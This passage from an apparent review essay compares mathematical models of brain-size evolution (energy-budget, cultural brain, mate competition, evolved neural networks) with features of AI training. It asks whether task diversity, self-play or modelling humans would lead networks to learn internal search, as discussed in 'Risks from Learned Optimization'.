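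Some abilities may have begun as specialized skills and later become more general. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* (Macchinizzi, Felisatti and Rugani, 2025) describes experiments on transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A ranks above C after learning that A ranks above B and B above C. Two species of paper wasp did this equally well with colours, although one lives in more complex groups. Honeybees, whose societies have no dominance hierarchy, failed. These results suggest that the ability is linked to tracking rank rather than to group complexity, although three species are too few to be sure. If it did evolve for tracking rank, the wasps can also apply it to colours, which are unrelated to their social lives.

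Mugan and MacIver suggest that brain circuits for planning could have first evolved for finding routes, and that animals later used them for social decisions. They cite recordings showing that when a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, activity in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, briefly represents places ahead of it. This is closer to direct evidence of planning than any result from the self-control tasks. Mugan and MacIver also name jumping spiders and cephalopods as the two groups of invertebrates with the best evidence of planning. Most of these animals hunt alone, so planning probably doesn't require group living, though they must deal with prey and predators that react to them.

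Selection can favour planning itself only if individuals differ in how well they plan, partly inherit those differences, and leave more offspring when they plan better. None of these studies establishes all three. The magpie study comes closest to linking planning with number of offspring, but its tasks don't separate planning from learning or restraint. Selection for a general ability to learn would explain most of the animal results at least as well as selection for planning.

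## What do mathematical models say would make brains grow?

Comparisons between living species leave the causes of brain growth open, and nobody can change an ancestral population's diet or social life and watch its brains evolve for a million years. A mathematical model allows a simplified version of that experiment. Researchers specify what a brain does for an animal and what resources it uses, let a simulated population evolve, then change one condition and run the model again. The result shows whether a proposed cause would be enough to produce large brains if the model's assumptions were true.

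McElreath, in *Sizing up human brain evolution* (2018), explains the advantage of mathematical models with an analogy to racing cars. Their design would be hard to understand by correlating engine size with mass and shape, because the best engine depends on the rest of the car. An engineer needs physical laws to predict which combinations work. Similarly, brains and bodies grow under shared limits on energy, so a correlation between brain size and one other trait is hard to interpret.

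A model can also predict how large a brain should be. A pressure that favours bigger brains still explains the human brain poorly if it would produce one weighing half a kilogram or three kilograms.

### Four ways to get energy

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model of this kind for humans and their extinct relatives. It follows a population of females, each of whom has an energy budget

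B = K e M^β,

where M is her body mass, K and β are constants, and e is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well she obtains energy. She first uses the budget to maintain her tissues. What remains goes into growth:

growth of tissue i = uᵢ (B − upkeep) / Eᵢ.

The model divides the body into three tissues: brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Eᵢ is the energy needed to build a kilogram of tissue i, and uᵢ is the share of growth energy that tissue i receives. These shares, which genes set at each age, are the traits that evolve. The researchers look for a growth strategy that no rare alternative can beat once the whole population uses it.

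A kilogram of brain needs about ten times as much energy for upkeep as a kilogram of other body tissue, but the brain also learns and stores skills for obtaining energy. In the model, an adult's skill is proportional to her brain mass, at about 3.1 terabytes per kilogram. This figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on an assumption about how much energy memory uses. The model gives a human adult 3.92 terabytes of skill, while a rough estimate of the storage capacity of the human neocortex is 600 terabytes.

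She uses her skills in four kinds of challenge. The last column of the table shows what happens when a challenge replaces some of the time she spends getting food by herself.

| Challenge | Example | What sets the difficulty | Effect on the adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | Foraging alone | A fixed environment | (Starting point) |
| Together against nature | Foraging with a partner | A fixed environment | Smaller brain |
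| Individual against individual | Outwitting a peer | The rival's skill | Smaller body; the brain may grow or shrink |
| Group against group | Two peers outwitting two others | The rival pair's skill | Usually a smaller brain and an even greater reduction in body size |

González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mixture of the four challenges that best predicted each species' adult brain and body mass. The best mixture for *Homo sapiens* was 60% alone against nature, 30% together against nature, no competition between individuals and 10% competition between groups. It produces an adult brain of 1.28 kg, close to the observed 1.31 kg for females.

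In this model cooperation makes brains smaller, so the 30% does not mean that cooperation caused 30% of the brain's growth. The mixture that best fits Neanderthals, whose brains were larger than ours, has 80% solitary challenges and 20% cooperative ones, so in the model our brains are smaller because we faced a greater share of cooperative challenges. González-Forero and Gardner conclude that ecological rather than social challenges drove the growth of the brain in the genus *Homo*.

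### Why cooperation shrinks brains

In every challenge, the proportion of time in which an individual succeeds is

S = c / (c + d),

where c is her competence and d is the difficulty. In the version that fits modern humans, c = exp(γx), where x is her skill and γ measures how much skill helps. The published values are γ = 0.6 per terabyte and d = 1.15 for a challenge against nature. We can use them to see what the model gives an individual for investing in her brain.

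An adult who forages alone succeeds 91% of the time with 4 terabytes of skill and 74% of the time with 2. If she forages with a partner, the model combines their skills by taking the geometric mean (the square root of the product), so when she has 2 terabytes and her partner has 4, the pair succeeds 83% of the time. A smaller brain therefore reduces her success much less than it would if she foraged alone, and she can use the energy she saves to reproduce. Every individual has the same incentive to rely on her partner, so brains shrink across the population.

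González-Forero and Gardner note that some animals fit this pattern. Among the African mole-rats, for instance, naked mole-rats are the most specialized for cooperative breeding and have the smallest relative brain size. But cooperation is unusually easy in the model because a partner always helps. Nobody has to choose a partner, notice cheating or repair a damaged relationship, which are the problems that require a large brain according to the social brain hypothesis. The model also uses one general kind of skill for all four challenges, which leaves no room for specialized social abilities.

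### Why arms races collapse

Competition gives an individual a strong reason to become more skilled. Against a rival with the same skill, she succeeds half the time. If both have 2 terabytes of skill and she alone increases hers to 4, she succeeds 77% of the time. Once her rivals also reach 4 terabytes, she succeeds half the time again, but everyone has a larger brain to maintain.

A small advantage over an equal rival raises success by about 15 percentage points per extra terabyte, however skilled the two are. An adult who forages alone with 4 terabytes gains only about 5 points per extra terabyte. This difference helps explain why competition between individuals can enlarge brains in the model. But equal rivals always get half of what they could, and competition doesn't change how much food the population gets on average, so larger brains use more energy without bringing in more food.

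The outcome can be a brain too large and a body too small to be human. With more competition, González-Forero and Gardner often found no stable large brain. In some runs, brain size rose and fell in cycles. In others, competitors became so skilled that growing a brain or body was no longer worthwhile, so natural selection favoured reproducing early and brain growth fell to zero. Humphrey expected his ratchet to stop when intelligence became a burden, but in this model it can stop earlier and reverse.

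The method is less suited to testing arms races that are still under way. González-Forero and Gardner discarded runs that did not settle on a strategy that was the best response to itself, so a mixture that produced continuing escalation could not be chosen as the best fit. Brain size in the human lineage changed for millions of years, and a model of only the endpoint cannot show whether competition helped along the way. The modelled population is also all female, which leaves out competition between males for mates.

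### Returns to skill and the possible role of culture

Human-sized brains appear in the model only if the returns to skill diminish weakly. In that case, the gain in success S per unit of skill in a solitary challenge is γS(1 − S), which falls as S approaches 100%. Under the alternative formula for competence, c = x^γ, the gain is γS(1 − S)/x. Because this gain is also divided by x, the skill the individual already has, learning more becomes less worthwhile much sooner.

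When individuals face only solitary challenges, strongly diminishing returns produce brains and bodies about as large as those of late *Homo erectus*, while weakly diminishing returns produce Neanderthal sizes. In the best-fitting reconstruction, a shift from strongly to weakly diminishing returns also accounts for the steep rise in relative brain size between *Homo ergaster* and *Homo heidelbergensis*.

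González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have caused this change. Someone learning alone soon runs out of things she can easily discover, but someone surrounded by skilled people can keep learning useful things. The timing is plausible. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) notes that the model places the change after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*, and that studies of stone tools suggest accumulated culture arose in the same period.

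However, nobody in the model learns from anybody else. The researchers chose the formula for returns, and things other than culture could make returns diminish slowly, such as an environment with many skills worth learning. If culture is the right explanation, the conclusion that ecological rather than social challenges enlarged the brain needs qualification. The challenges would still be ecological, but people could keep benefiting from larger brains only because they had others to teach them or to copy.

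### How much the fitted percentages can show

The percentages, such as 60% of time spent on solitary challenges, are the settings that made the model's output match measured brains and bodies, not observations of ancient humans. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say they know of no data that could test the mixtures of challenges for *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals.

A close match is also easier to obtain than it looks. The four percentages must add up to 100, so the researchers could set three of them freely. For each species, they also chose one of two formulas for the returns to skill and one of three for how partners combine their skills. They made all these choices to match two numbers, adult brain mass and adult body mass. Mixtures with similar percentages fitted *Homo sapiens* almost as well.

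Most of the model's values for how much energy tissues use come from measurements, which gives it a firmer basis. But González-Forero and Gardner chose nine other parameters by hand, including those for the energy used in learning and the difficulty of foraging. They picked values that reproduced human growth well when individuals faced only solitary challenges, then kept those values fixed while adding social challenges. This choice may favour the ecological explanation. Retuning the same parameters with cooperation or competition included would be a fairer test.

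The model fits adult sizes and also gives roughly the right ages for childhood, adolescence and adulthood. But the ages are partly a result of the hand-picked values, and the brain grows too slowly in early childhood. McElreath calls the ecological explanation the clear winner within the model, but notes that some predictions are sensitive to details such as how skill translates into reproduction. The results cannot settle the disputes about monkeys and birds because, as he warns, they have no clear significance for other species.

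### Brain growth without direct selection for brains

The 2018 study calculated only the endpoint of evolution. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, used the same model to simulate how brain size evolved over time. He began with ancestors that had brains and bodies about the size of those of *Australopithecus*, then gave them more solitary challenges, fewer cooperative ones and weakly diminishing returns to skill. Their bodies immediately reached sizes similar to those of *Homo habilis*, before any genetic change. Adult brain mass then evolved from about 0.6 kg to about 1.3 kg.

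Selection in this model does not act directly on brain size. Everyone has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and fertility depends only on the number of ovarian follicles that are ready to release an egg. Brain size changes only through its genetic covariance with follicle count, which measures how far the same mutations affect both. In simplified form,

change in brain size ∝ Σ (covariance with follicle count at age j) × (selection on follicle count at age j),

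where the sum runs over all ages. If every covariance were zero, brains would not evolve at all. González-Forero finds that the covariance is positive for follicles later in life. An individual who grows a larger brain in childhood can acquire more skill, obtain more energy as an adult and produce more follicles.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore describe the human brain in the model as a by-product of selection for fertility. The term is correct in their technical sense, but it could mislead, because the brain in the model supplies the energy for reproduction, and most biologists would usually count that as a reason for selection to favour it. The lack of direct selection also follows from the model's assumptions about survival and fertility, so it is not a finding about real brains. If the model assumed that clever animals were better at escaping predators, for example, survival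 would depend on skill, and selection could act on skill directly.

More importantly, the same conditions can lead to different outcomes depending on the ancestor's growth pattern. The conditions fitted to *Homo sapiens* produce a human-sized brain if the ancestor develops a large body. If the ancestor develops a small body, the same conditions lead to individuals with no brain growth that reproduce briefly while young. When all challenges are solitary, both kinds of ancestor evolve large brains. Two lineages could therefore face the same mix of ecological and social pressures and still evolve very different brains, which is another reason to expect weak correlations between these pressures and brain size across species.

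The fossil record supports some of the simulated histories better than others. The simulated path to *Homo sapiens* passes through realistic combinations of brain and body size. But the simulated Neanderthals reach their final brain size too early, and the simulated *Homo habilis* brain swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling near the right value. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles attribute the swings partly to the sudden change in conditions. They propose testing many versions of the model against fossils, which is now practical because a run takes about four minutes instead of three or four days.

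### The cultural brain model

Culture is an explicit part of the model in Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. It makes three assumptions:

- A larger brain reduces an animal's fitness if it brings no benefit, because it needs more energy, takes longer to develop and makes birth harder.
- A larger brain can store and manage more adaptive knowledge, meaning information that helps an animal survive or reproduce.
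- More adaptive knowledge increases fitness.

The knowledge can be about anything useful, including food, predators, tools and rivals. An animal can discover it alone or learn it from others. Groups whose members know more can support more members, so group size evolves along with the brain rather than being assumed large from the start.

The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals who know nothing and learn only by themselves, and it usually runs for 200,000 generations. An individual's risk of dying rises with the square of brain size. Without knowledge, the risk is 25% at size 50 and 100% at size 100. Knowledge reduces this risk and can also increase the number of offspring. Brain size limits how much knowledge an individual can hold, but a brain may hold less than its limit.

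Transmission fidelity is the proportion of another individual's knowledge that a learner acquires on average. If an animal can discover 10 units of knowledge alone or copy others with 90% fidelity, copying is better on average only when the individual it copies knows more than about 11 units. If each generation only copied the previous one, 35% of the original knowledge would remain after ten generations at 90% fidelity, compared with 90% at 99% fidelity.

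In the simulation, the results of copying vary, so a learner sometimes knows more than the individual it copied. If others can recognize such learners and copy them, these accidental improvements spread. A large group produces more improvements and gives learners more individuals to choose from. But some individual has to discover the first useful knowledge alone, and a social learner whose brain is larger than its parent's cannot immediately fill the extra space with knowledge.

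The other main influence is the return to knowledge, which is how much a given amount of knowledge improves survival. Muthukrishna and colleagues call this the richness of the ecology, for short. In a rich environment, a little knowledge may give access to a lot of food, which can support a larger brain. The model predicts larger brains where the return is greater, particularly for social learners.

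Three outcomes are possible, depending on these conditions. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* tested the asocial outcome, in which animals learn mainly by themselves, with data on octopuses and their relatives. It reports that most conditions in the simulation favour this outcome. Brains can still become large if individual learning brings enough food. Under a smaller range of conditions, animals learn mostly from one another. In this cultural regime, brain size, group size, knowledge and the length of the juvenile period tend to rise together.

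A still narrower range of conditions leads to cumulative culture, in which knowledge builds up over generations until no individual could rediscover it in a lifetime. More knowledge supports larger groups and favours larger brains, which then store and improve more knowledge. High fidelity in social learning helps to start this feedback. The feedback is less likely when a few individuals have most of the offspring. Such a mating system can speed up early brain growth, but it reduces the variation from which social learners could benefit. A species with cumulative culture depends on it, and losing fidelity or access to knowledge would favour smaller brains again.

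The model can explain why both diet and group size might correlate with brain size, even if neither is the sole cause. In the model, knowledge allows groups to grow and larger groups then supply more knowledge, which reverses the usual social explanation. The supporting evidence is weaker than the number of matching patterns suggests, because Muthukrishna and colleagues compared their simulations mainly with correlations that other researchers had already published, including the disputed one between brain size and group size in primates. The model also measures brains in arbitrary units, so its predictions, unlike those of the energy model, cannot be tested against actual brain weights.

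### Models in which social life drives intelligence

Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that different formal versions of the social brain hypothesis describe different processes, including deception between partners, coordination in large groups, collaboration against rival groups and learning how to win mates. A model in which one of these processes does not increase brain size therefore does not rule out the others.

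*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) models competition for mates. Genes control how much a male's brain can hold and how well he learns. Males invent strategies for gaining an advantage over other males and can learn strategies from one another. At first the population contains only newly invented strategies. Once strategies begin to spread, males who can learn and store more of them have more offspring, and larger brains in turn support more strategies. This feedback keeps enlarging brains until the disadvantages of a large brain stop it. Gavrilets and Vose estimate that significant cognitive abilities could evolve in 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years at 25 years per generation.

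Social competition clearly enlarges brains in this model, but the effect also depends on culture. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* describes the model as an example of cultural drive, in which selection favours good learners because they acquire valuable skills from others. Any skill can have this effect if it is hard to learn, easy to copy accurately for those with the ability, and helpful for reproduction. Here, competition for mates provides the reward, and learning from others supplies the growing stock of strategies that makes extra capacity useful.

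In 2012, Luke McNally, Sam Brown and Andrew Jackson evolved small artificial neural networks that played social dilemmas against one another. In a typical dilemma, each player gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate. The networks could change in size and structure from one generation to the next. Selection favoured greater intelligence as groups became more cooperative, because a network that returns favours has to respond to what its partner did, whereas one that always cheats needs no information about its partner. Clever strategies could then create selection for still cleverer ones, as the Machiavellian hypothesis proposes.

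*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) later extended the argument. If animals help only those who seem cooperative, an animal that can seem cooperative while cheating gets help without giving it. Cooperation then creates a new kind of competition, so treating cooperation and competition as separate pressures may leave out the interaction that matters most.

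The evolved networks also represent decisions more directly than the other models, which reduce cognition to a single quantity such as skill, knowledge or capacity. But success in these games is not evidence of planning, because a player can return a favour just by remembering its partner's last move.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | Main assumptions | What drives growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
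| Energy budget | Skills bring food; partners always help; rivals compete for energy | Solitary challenges with weakly diminishing returns | Human-sized brains; cooperation shrinks them and arms races can collapse |
| Cultural brain | Brains store useful knowledge, which animals discover or copy | High returns to knowledge and, for social learners, accurate copying | Large brains with or without social learning; runaway growth in a narrow range of conditions |
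| Competition for mates | Males invent and copy strategies; large brains have disadvantages | Reproductive advantage over other males | Runaway growth until the disadvantages stop it |
| Evolved neural networks | Partners can cheat; networks can change in size and structure | Reciprocity and responding to clever partners | Selection for intelligence, with possible arms races |

The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how other individuals' abilities affect the value of one's own. In the energy model, partners get food together, so an individual can benefit from knowledge that only her partner has. Her partner's skill substitutes for her own, which favours smaller brains. In the cultural model, an individual benefits from others' knowledge mainly by learning it, which favours brains large enough to hold it. In the neural-network model, a partner may cheat,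 so an individual needs some intelligence to benefit from cooperation at all.

The models of competition differ in what the winner gets. In the energy model, rivals compete for the energy that maintains their brains, so an arms race can undermine the energy supply it depends on. In the mating model, males compete to father offspring. Losing does not reduce the energy a male has for his brain, and brain growth levels off when the disadvantages of a larger brain match its reproductive benefit.

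The energy model gives the best account of how much energy brains use, because it relies on metabolic measurements. Its prediction that competition may not sustain large brains therefore deserves attention, at least when animals compete for food. Its finding that cooperation shrinks brains is less persuasive for monkeys and apes, because it depends on partners who never cheat. A useful next test would keep the energy budget but let individuals choose partners, withhold help and learn from one another. If brains still shrank as cooperation increased, the social explanation would be much less plausible than it is now.

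## Which features of AI training resemble foraging and social pressures?

Hubinger and colleagues named two features of a training task that might favour learned optimization. A diverse environment corresponds roughly to the ecological explanation of large brains, and the presence of people whose behaviour a network has to predict corresponds to the social explanation. They supported both with theoretical arguments rather than experiments, because they expected learned optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also thought it would be hard to tell whether a particular network was searching.

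### Why diversity might favour search

Some tasks don't need search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training can build those rules into the network. Chess and Go have far too many positions for this to work well, and when Hubinger and colleagues were writing, the best programs used a tree search that programmers had written by hand. The researchers thought an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search itself.

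"Risks from Learned Optimization" bases its explanation on when the work of choosing is done. Finding a good policy means ruling out bad ones, and the paper measures this work in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining options. Ten bits, for example, reduce 1,024 policies to one. The base optimizer can do this work during training by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it at run time by searching for a good action. Tuned responses have to cover every situation the network might meet, but a search only has to find a good action for the current one.

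Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a toy model. An environment has N instances, such as the levels of a game, and each requires a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a network that can do x bits of search in any instance uses up f(x) of them. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuned responses, and training has to divide them among the N instances. Each instance therefore gets a total of

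(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. The search term x is not divided by N because the same search procedure works in every instance.

Suppose, for illustration, that P = 1000 and f(x) = 50x. Training can then build at most 20 bits of search.

| Number of instances (N) | Bits per instance with no search (x = 0) | Bits per instance with full search (x = 20) |
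|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |

Tuned responses do much better than search with 10 instances, but search does better with 100. The switch comes at 50 because adding one bit to every instance takes one bit of training per instance through tuning, but 50 bits in total through search, however many instances there are. More training would not move the switch.

The switch is sudden only because every bit of search is equally hard to build. If each bit were harder to build than the last, with f(x) = 2.5x² for example, the best x would be N/5, up to the maximum of 20. The network would then do 2 bits of search with 10 instances, 10 bits with 50 and 20 bits with 100. We would then expect networks to combine tuned responses with some search, rather than divide cleanly into two types.

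### Other agents as a source of diversity

Hubinger and colleagues do not apply the toy model to rivals, but it is easy to extend. Suppose the ten instances are ten maps, and a network explores each one alone. Tuned responses provide 100 bits, and search provides 20. If we add an opponent that follows one of ten strategies, each needing a different reply on each map, the number of instances rises from 10 to 100. Tuned responses then provide only 10 bits, while search still provides 20. In this invented case, adding an opponent gives search the advantage simply by making the task more diverse.

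*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, against several separate pools of opponents. Each pool forced it to learn particular strategies, and the resulting agents could cope with many different opponents.

Playing against an opponent that is still learning could favour search even more, because the opponent may adopt a strategy that was not in the training data. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the base optimizer can adjust a network's responses to a new situation only after the network has encountered it, whereas a network that searches can adapt immediately.

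The extension depends heavily on the assumption that instances share nothing. If the network could instead learn ten skills for maps and ten for opponents, and combine them freely, training would have to tune 20 skills rather than 100 separate replies. Each skill would get 50 bits, and tuned responses would again be the better option. If running away worked against every opponent, N would stay at 10. N depends on how many different replies the opponents require, not on how many opponents there are. Similarly, group size is a poor measure of how demanding an animal's social life is.

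The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the model's account of search. To search, a network has to predict the results of its actions. One search procedure can serve every chess position because the rules never change. If each instance had its own rules, the network would have to learn each set, and f(x) would increase with N. Hubinger and colleagues concede that f(x) is not completely independent of N, and that N is vague because there are several ways to divide an environment into instances. Their argument is most convincing when situations require different actions but follow the same rules, as with varied opponents in a single game.

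A network might learn a general method without diverse training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that has to produce a path through one long, complicated maze. Listing every turn would take more information than describing a general method for finding paths. If training strongly favoured short descriptions, it might produce a network that could solve any maze after seeing only one.

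Training may not find a search procedure even when search has an advantage. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, so it needs a path along which performance improves more or less continuously, and a half-built search procedure may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem "reachability". The toy model leaves it out by assuming that f(x) bits are always enough to build the search.

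### Predicting agents that search

According to the human-modelling argument, a network that predicts people may have to reason about search, because people often choose by comparing options. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the network could reuse the same mechanism to choose its own actions. Predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, including motives for preferring one option to another.

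In the toy model, this argument concerns f(x) rather than N. Other agents would make search easier to build, because part of the machinery would already exist for predicting them. If this reduced f(x) from 50x to 20x, search would start to win at 20 instances instead of 50. A social environment could therefore favour search even if it added no diversity.

The argument can fail at several points. A network may be able to predict people well enough from their habits without simulating their decisions, just as the lemurs in the food-stealing test could succeed by avoiding food in front of a face. Even a network that simulates other people's decisions may not use that ability to make its own. To do so, it would have to connect the simulation to its own actions and evaluate the results by its own objective.

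The argument also assumes that the other agents search, as people do, but another neural network may not. If two networks in self-play both react by learned rules, neither gains by modelling a search that the other does not perform. The human-modelling argument could explain how search spreads once some agents have it, but not how it first appears among simple networks.

### Other counterparts and their limits

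The remaining biological pressures also have counterparts in training, though none matches exactly.

| Pressure on animals | Counterpart in training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patchy food | Procedurally generated levels | A forager returns to the same trees, but a network may never see the same level twice |
| Rivals | Self-play | Losing does not reduce the network's resources |
| Partners | Cooperative training | The agents often have no reason to cheat |
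| Limited energy | Limits on the number of weights or on run-time computation | Developers set the limits, and unused weights don't make the network less successful |
| Culture | Pretraining on human text | The text doesn't respond to the network |

In procedural generation, a program builds each new level from random numbers, which is an easy way to make N very large. Memories of old levels don't help in a new one, so these levels reward methods that work anywhere. They are more like the unfamiliar conditions a bird meets when it colonizes a new habitat than like Katharine Milton's fruit puzzle, which rewards memory of one particular forest. A closer counterpart to searching for fruit would be one large world that the network keeps returning to as the seasons change.

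Someone also has to design the environments. According to *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), a network that learns alone needs ever more environments to keep improving, and making them is as laborious as designing video games. The paper calls this the "problem problem" and proposes using other learning agents instead. Each change in one agent's strategy then gives the others something new to learn, a process called an autocurriculum.

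Self-play is the most familiar case of social pressure in AI training. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that a beginner trained only against a grandmaster would never win, so it would never receive the reward it needs to learn. A copy of the learner is always at about its own level, so the opponent improves as the learner does, as in Humphrey's ratchet. But a network that loses a game keeps all its weights and computing time, so self-play is closer to the model in which males compete for mates than to the energy model, in which arms races can collapse.

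Cooperative training often leaves out most of what makes companions demanding, because designers commonly align the agents' rewards and an agent then has nothing to gain by cheating its partners. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say these methods tend to be brittle and generalize poorly to new situations. The nearest equivalent in nature is a group of close relatives rather than a typical monkey group. They note that reciprocity, coalitions and brain size all decline as kinship increases within groups of social mammals. A fairer test of the social explanation would give agents partly conflicting interests and let them meet repeatedly.

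A task can also have social content without involving another learner. In *The SocialAI School* (2023), an agent has to interact with a scripted companion to reach an apple, for example by following its pointing gesture. The environments are procedurally generated and draw on experiments with children. The companion never learns, so in the toy model this would count as ordinary task diversity. Researchers who compare "social" with "non-social" training therefore need to specify whether the other agent adapts.

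Natural selection can shrink a brain that uses more energy than it is worth, but training usually doesn't shrink a network to save computation. Developers usually choose the network's size beforehand, and ordinary gradient descent does not remove weights the network doesn't need. Limits on different resources can also have opposite effects. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour search, because a search procedure is compact, but a penalty on computing time to discourage it, because the network has to repeat the search whenever it acts.

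Many language models have a built-in time limit of this kind. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an article that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four sequential operations, so it can take about 500 consecutive steps before it produces the next token (a word or part of a word). To do a longer calculation, it has to write out intermediate results and read them back. The "reasoning models" released since late 2024 do much more of this. A limit on internal steps may therefore move some of the search into the text a model writes, where the definition of learned optimization is harder to apply.

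### Human text as culture

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly written by people. This stage, called pretraining, resembles culture because it gives the model knowledge it did not have to discover. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that human cultural evolution produced the data used to train the most capable systems.

The text also reflects social life, because people wrote it to persuade, teach, bargain and deceive. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that modelling humans could help a network predict data that humans produced, even when the task does not explicitly involve people. In *Social Neuro AI*, Bolotta (2021) criticizes AI research for mostly taking a "solipsistic" view of intelligence as the property of an isolated individual. A language model only partly fits that description. Although it does not interact with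 others during pretraining, it learns from the products of millions of social interactions.

Pretraining lacks live interaction. A negotiator in a transcript does not change tactics when the model predicts the next sentence badly, so the model never has to anticipate reactions to its own behaviour. Humphrey thought that anticipating such reactions was what made social life demanding. Later stages of training can add interaction.

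*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* also warns against assuming that a model takes on the traits of the people it predicts. A model can predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk, and predict friendly behaviour without becoming friendly. This argument is convincing for states and feelings, but less convincing for planning. To predict the next move in a game between strong chess players, a model has to work out which moves are good or have learned enough patterns to recognize them. In an unfamiliar position, it may have to do much of the same calculation as the player. Predicting planners could therefore encourage a model to plan, even if it does not share their goals.

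Human text could also make search less necessary, because it contains solutions to many problems, and a model that has learned these solutions has less need to search for them. Copying similarly reduces the need for intelligence in Humphrey's account of foraging. The overall effect probably depends on how often the text gives the result of a plan without the reasoning behind it, and how often that result is new.

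Pretraining text covers a very wide range of subjects, so it provides task diversity as well as pressure to model people, and a larger collection usually adds more of both. This makes the ecological and social explanations hard to separate using pretraining text. If a language model learns to plan, researchers cannot tell from its pretraining whether the variety of problems or the need to model people was responsible.

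### Is evolution evidence about training?

These comparisons are useful only if natural selection and gradient descent are similar enough for results about one to tell us something about the other. Mathematically, they have a lot in common. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that both fit the equation

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here Δθ is the change in a set of traits or weights, and f describes how performance changes with each of them. M rescales the step, b covers other systematic changes, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, M represents how much each trait varies in the population and which traits vary together. In basic gradient descent, M scales the step equally in every direction.

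Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, evolution behaves like gradient descent in the limit, and that neural network training calculates the same update much more efficiently. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites a proof by Kucharavy and colleagues of such an equivalence for one class of evolutionary algorithms.

The shared mathematics supports the modest conclusion that both processes can miss a useful structure that brings no benefit until it is complete, because both improve performance step by step without foresight. But Frank presents his equation as a description of change, not an empirical hypothesis. It does not predict which structures will evolve in a particular environment, so it cannot show that an environment that favoured planning in animals would also favour it in networks.

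One major difference between natural selection and gradient descent is that selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that plans well but has a weak immune system may die without offspring, and its genes for good planning disappear with the rest. Gradient descent instead calculates how a small change in each weight would affect performance, then adjusts all the weights accordingly.

Evolution and AI training also store what they learn differently. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* puts the capacity of the human genome at about 750 megabytes. The 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. The genome has to specify how to build a whole brain, so evolution needs compact solutions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this "information funnel" may have favoured search in animals, since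 a search procedure can replace a long list of responses. Gradient descent sets each weight directly and has more room for such a list. Planning in animals may therefore lead us to overestimate how likely networks are to learn optimization.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* makes a "wild guess" that Llama 3.1 405B is mostly a huge collection of shallow memorized patterns, with some deeper structures. That would fit the larger storage space, but the article gives no direct evidence from inside the network. It adds that the systems of August 2025 already seemed less shallow.

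People also choose the pressures in AI training, whereas nobody chose the pressures that monkeys evolved under. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild, because developers have goals, understand something about their systems and can make large changes at once. They are discussing whether AI systems will become selfish, but the argument applies here too. If diversity does favour search, developers can limit that diversity by training separate systems on narrow tasks, an option that Hubinger and colleagues raise. The closest biological comparison may then be the guppies bred for larger brains. These guppies also improved on unrelated tasks, which shows that people who choose a pressure do not necessarily control all its effects.

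Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison more completely, arguing against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while natural selection takes a single step in the same time. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Human progress accelerated once culture preserved some of that learning, and Pope sees no similar bottleneck in AI training. He concludes that if we know what caused something in evolution, and AI development lacks that cause, evolution gives us no reason to expect the same thing in AI.

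Pope's rule does not settle the question about planning. Biologists do not yet know what made animals plan, so we can't say that the cause is absent from AI training. For the same reason, it is hard to use evolution as evidence that AI training will produce planning. At present, the biology is more useful for choosing experiments than for predicting their results.

Gradient descent changes the network that acts, whereas natural selection changes genes, which build a brain that keeps learning throughout the animal's life. Pope thinks this lifetime learning is a more informative comparison for AI training than evolution is. If he is right, studies that compare species are less relevant than studies of individuals raised in different conditions. For example, experience may explain why magpies in large groups and cichlids in crowded shell beds differ from others of their species. That would weaken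 the case that social life caused larger brains to evolve, but it would make these animals a better guide to how other agents affect a network during training.

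## Does training on many different tasks produce networks that plan?

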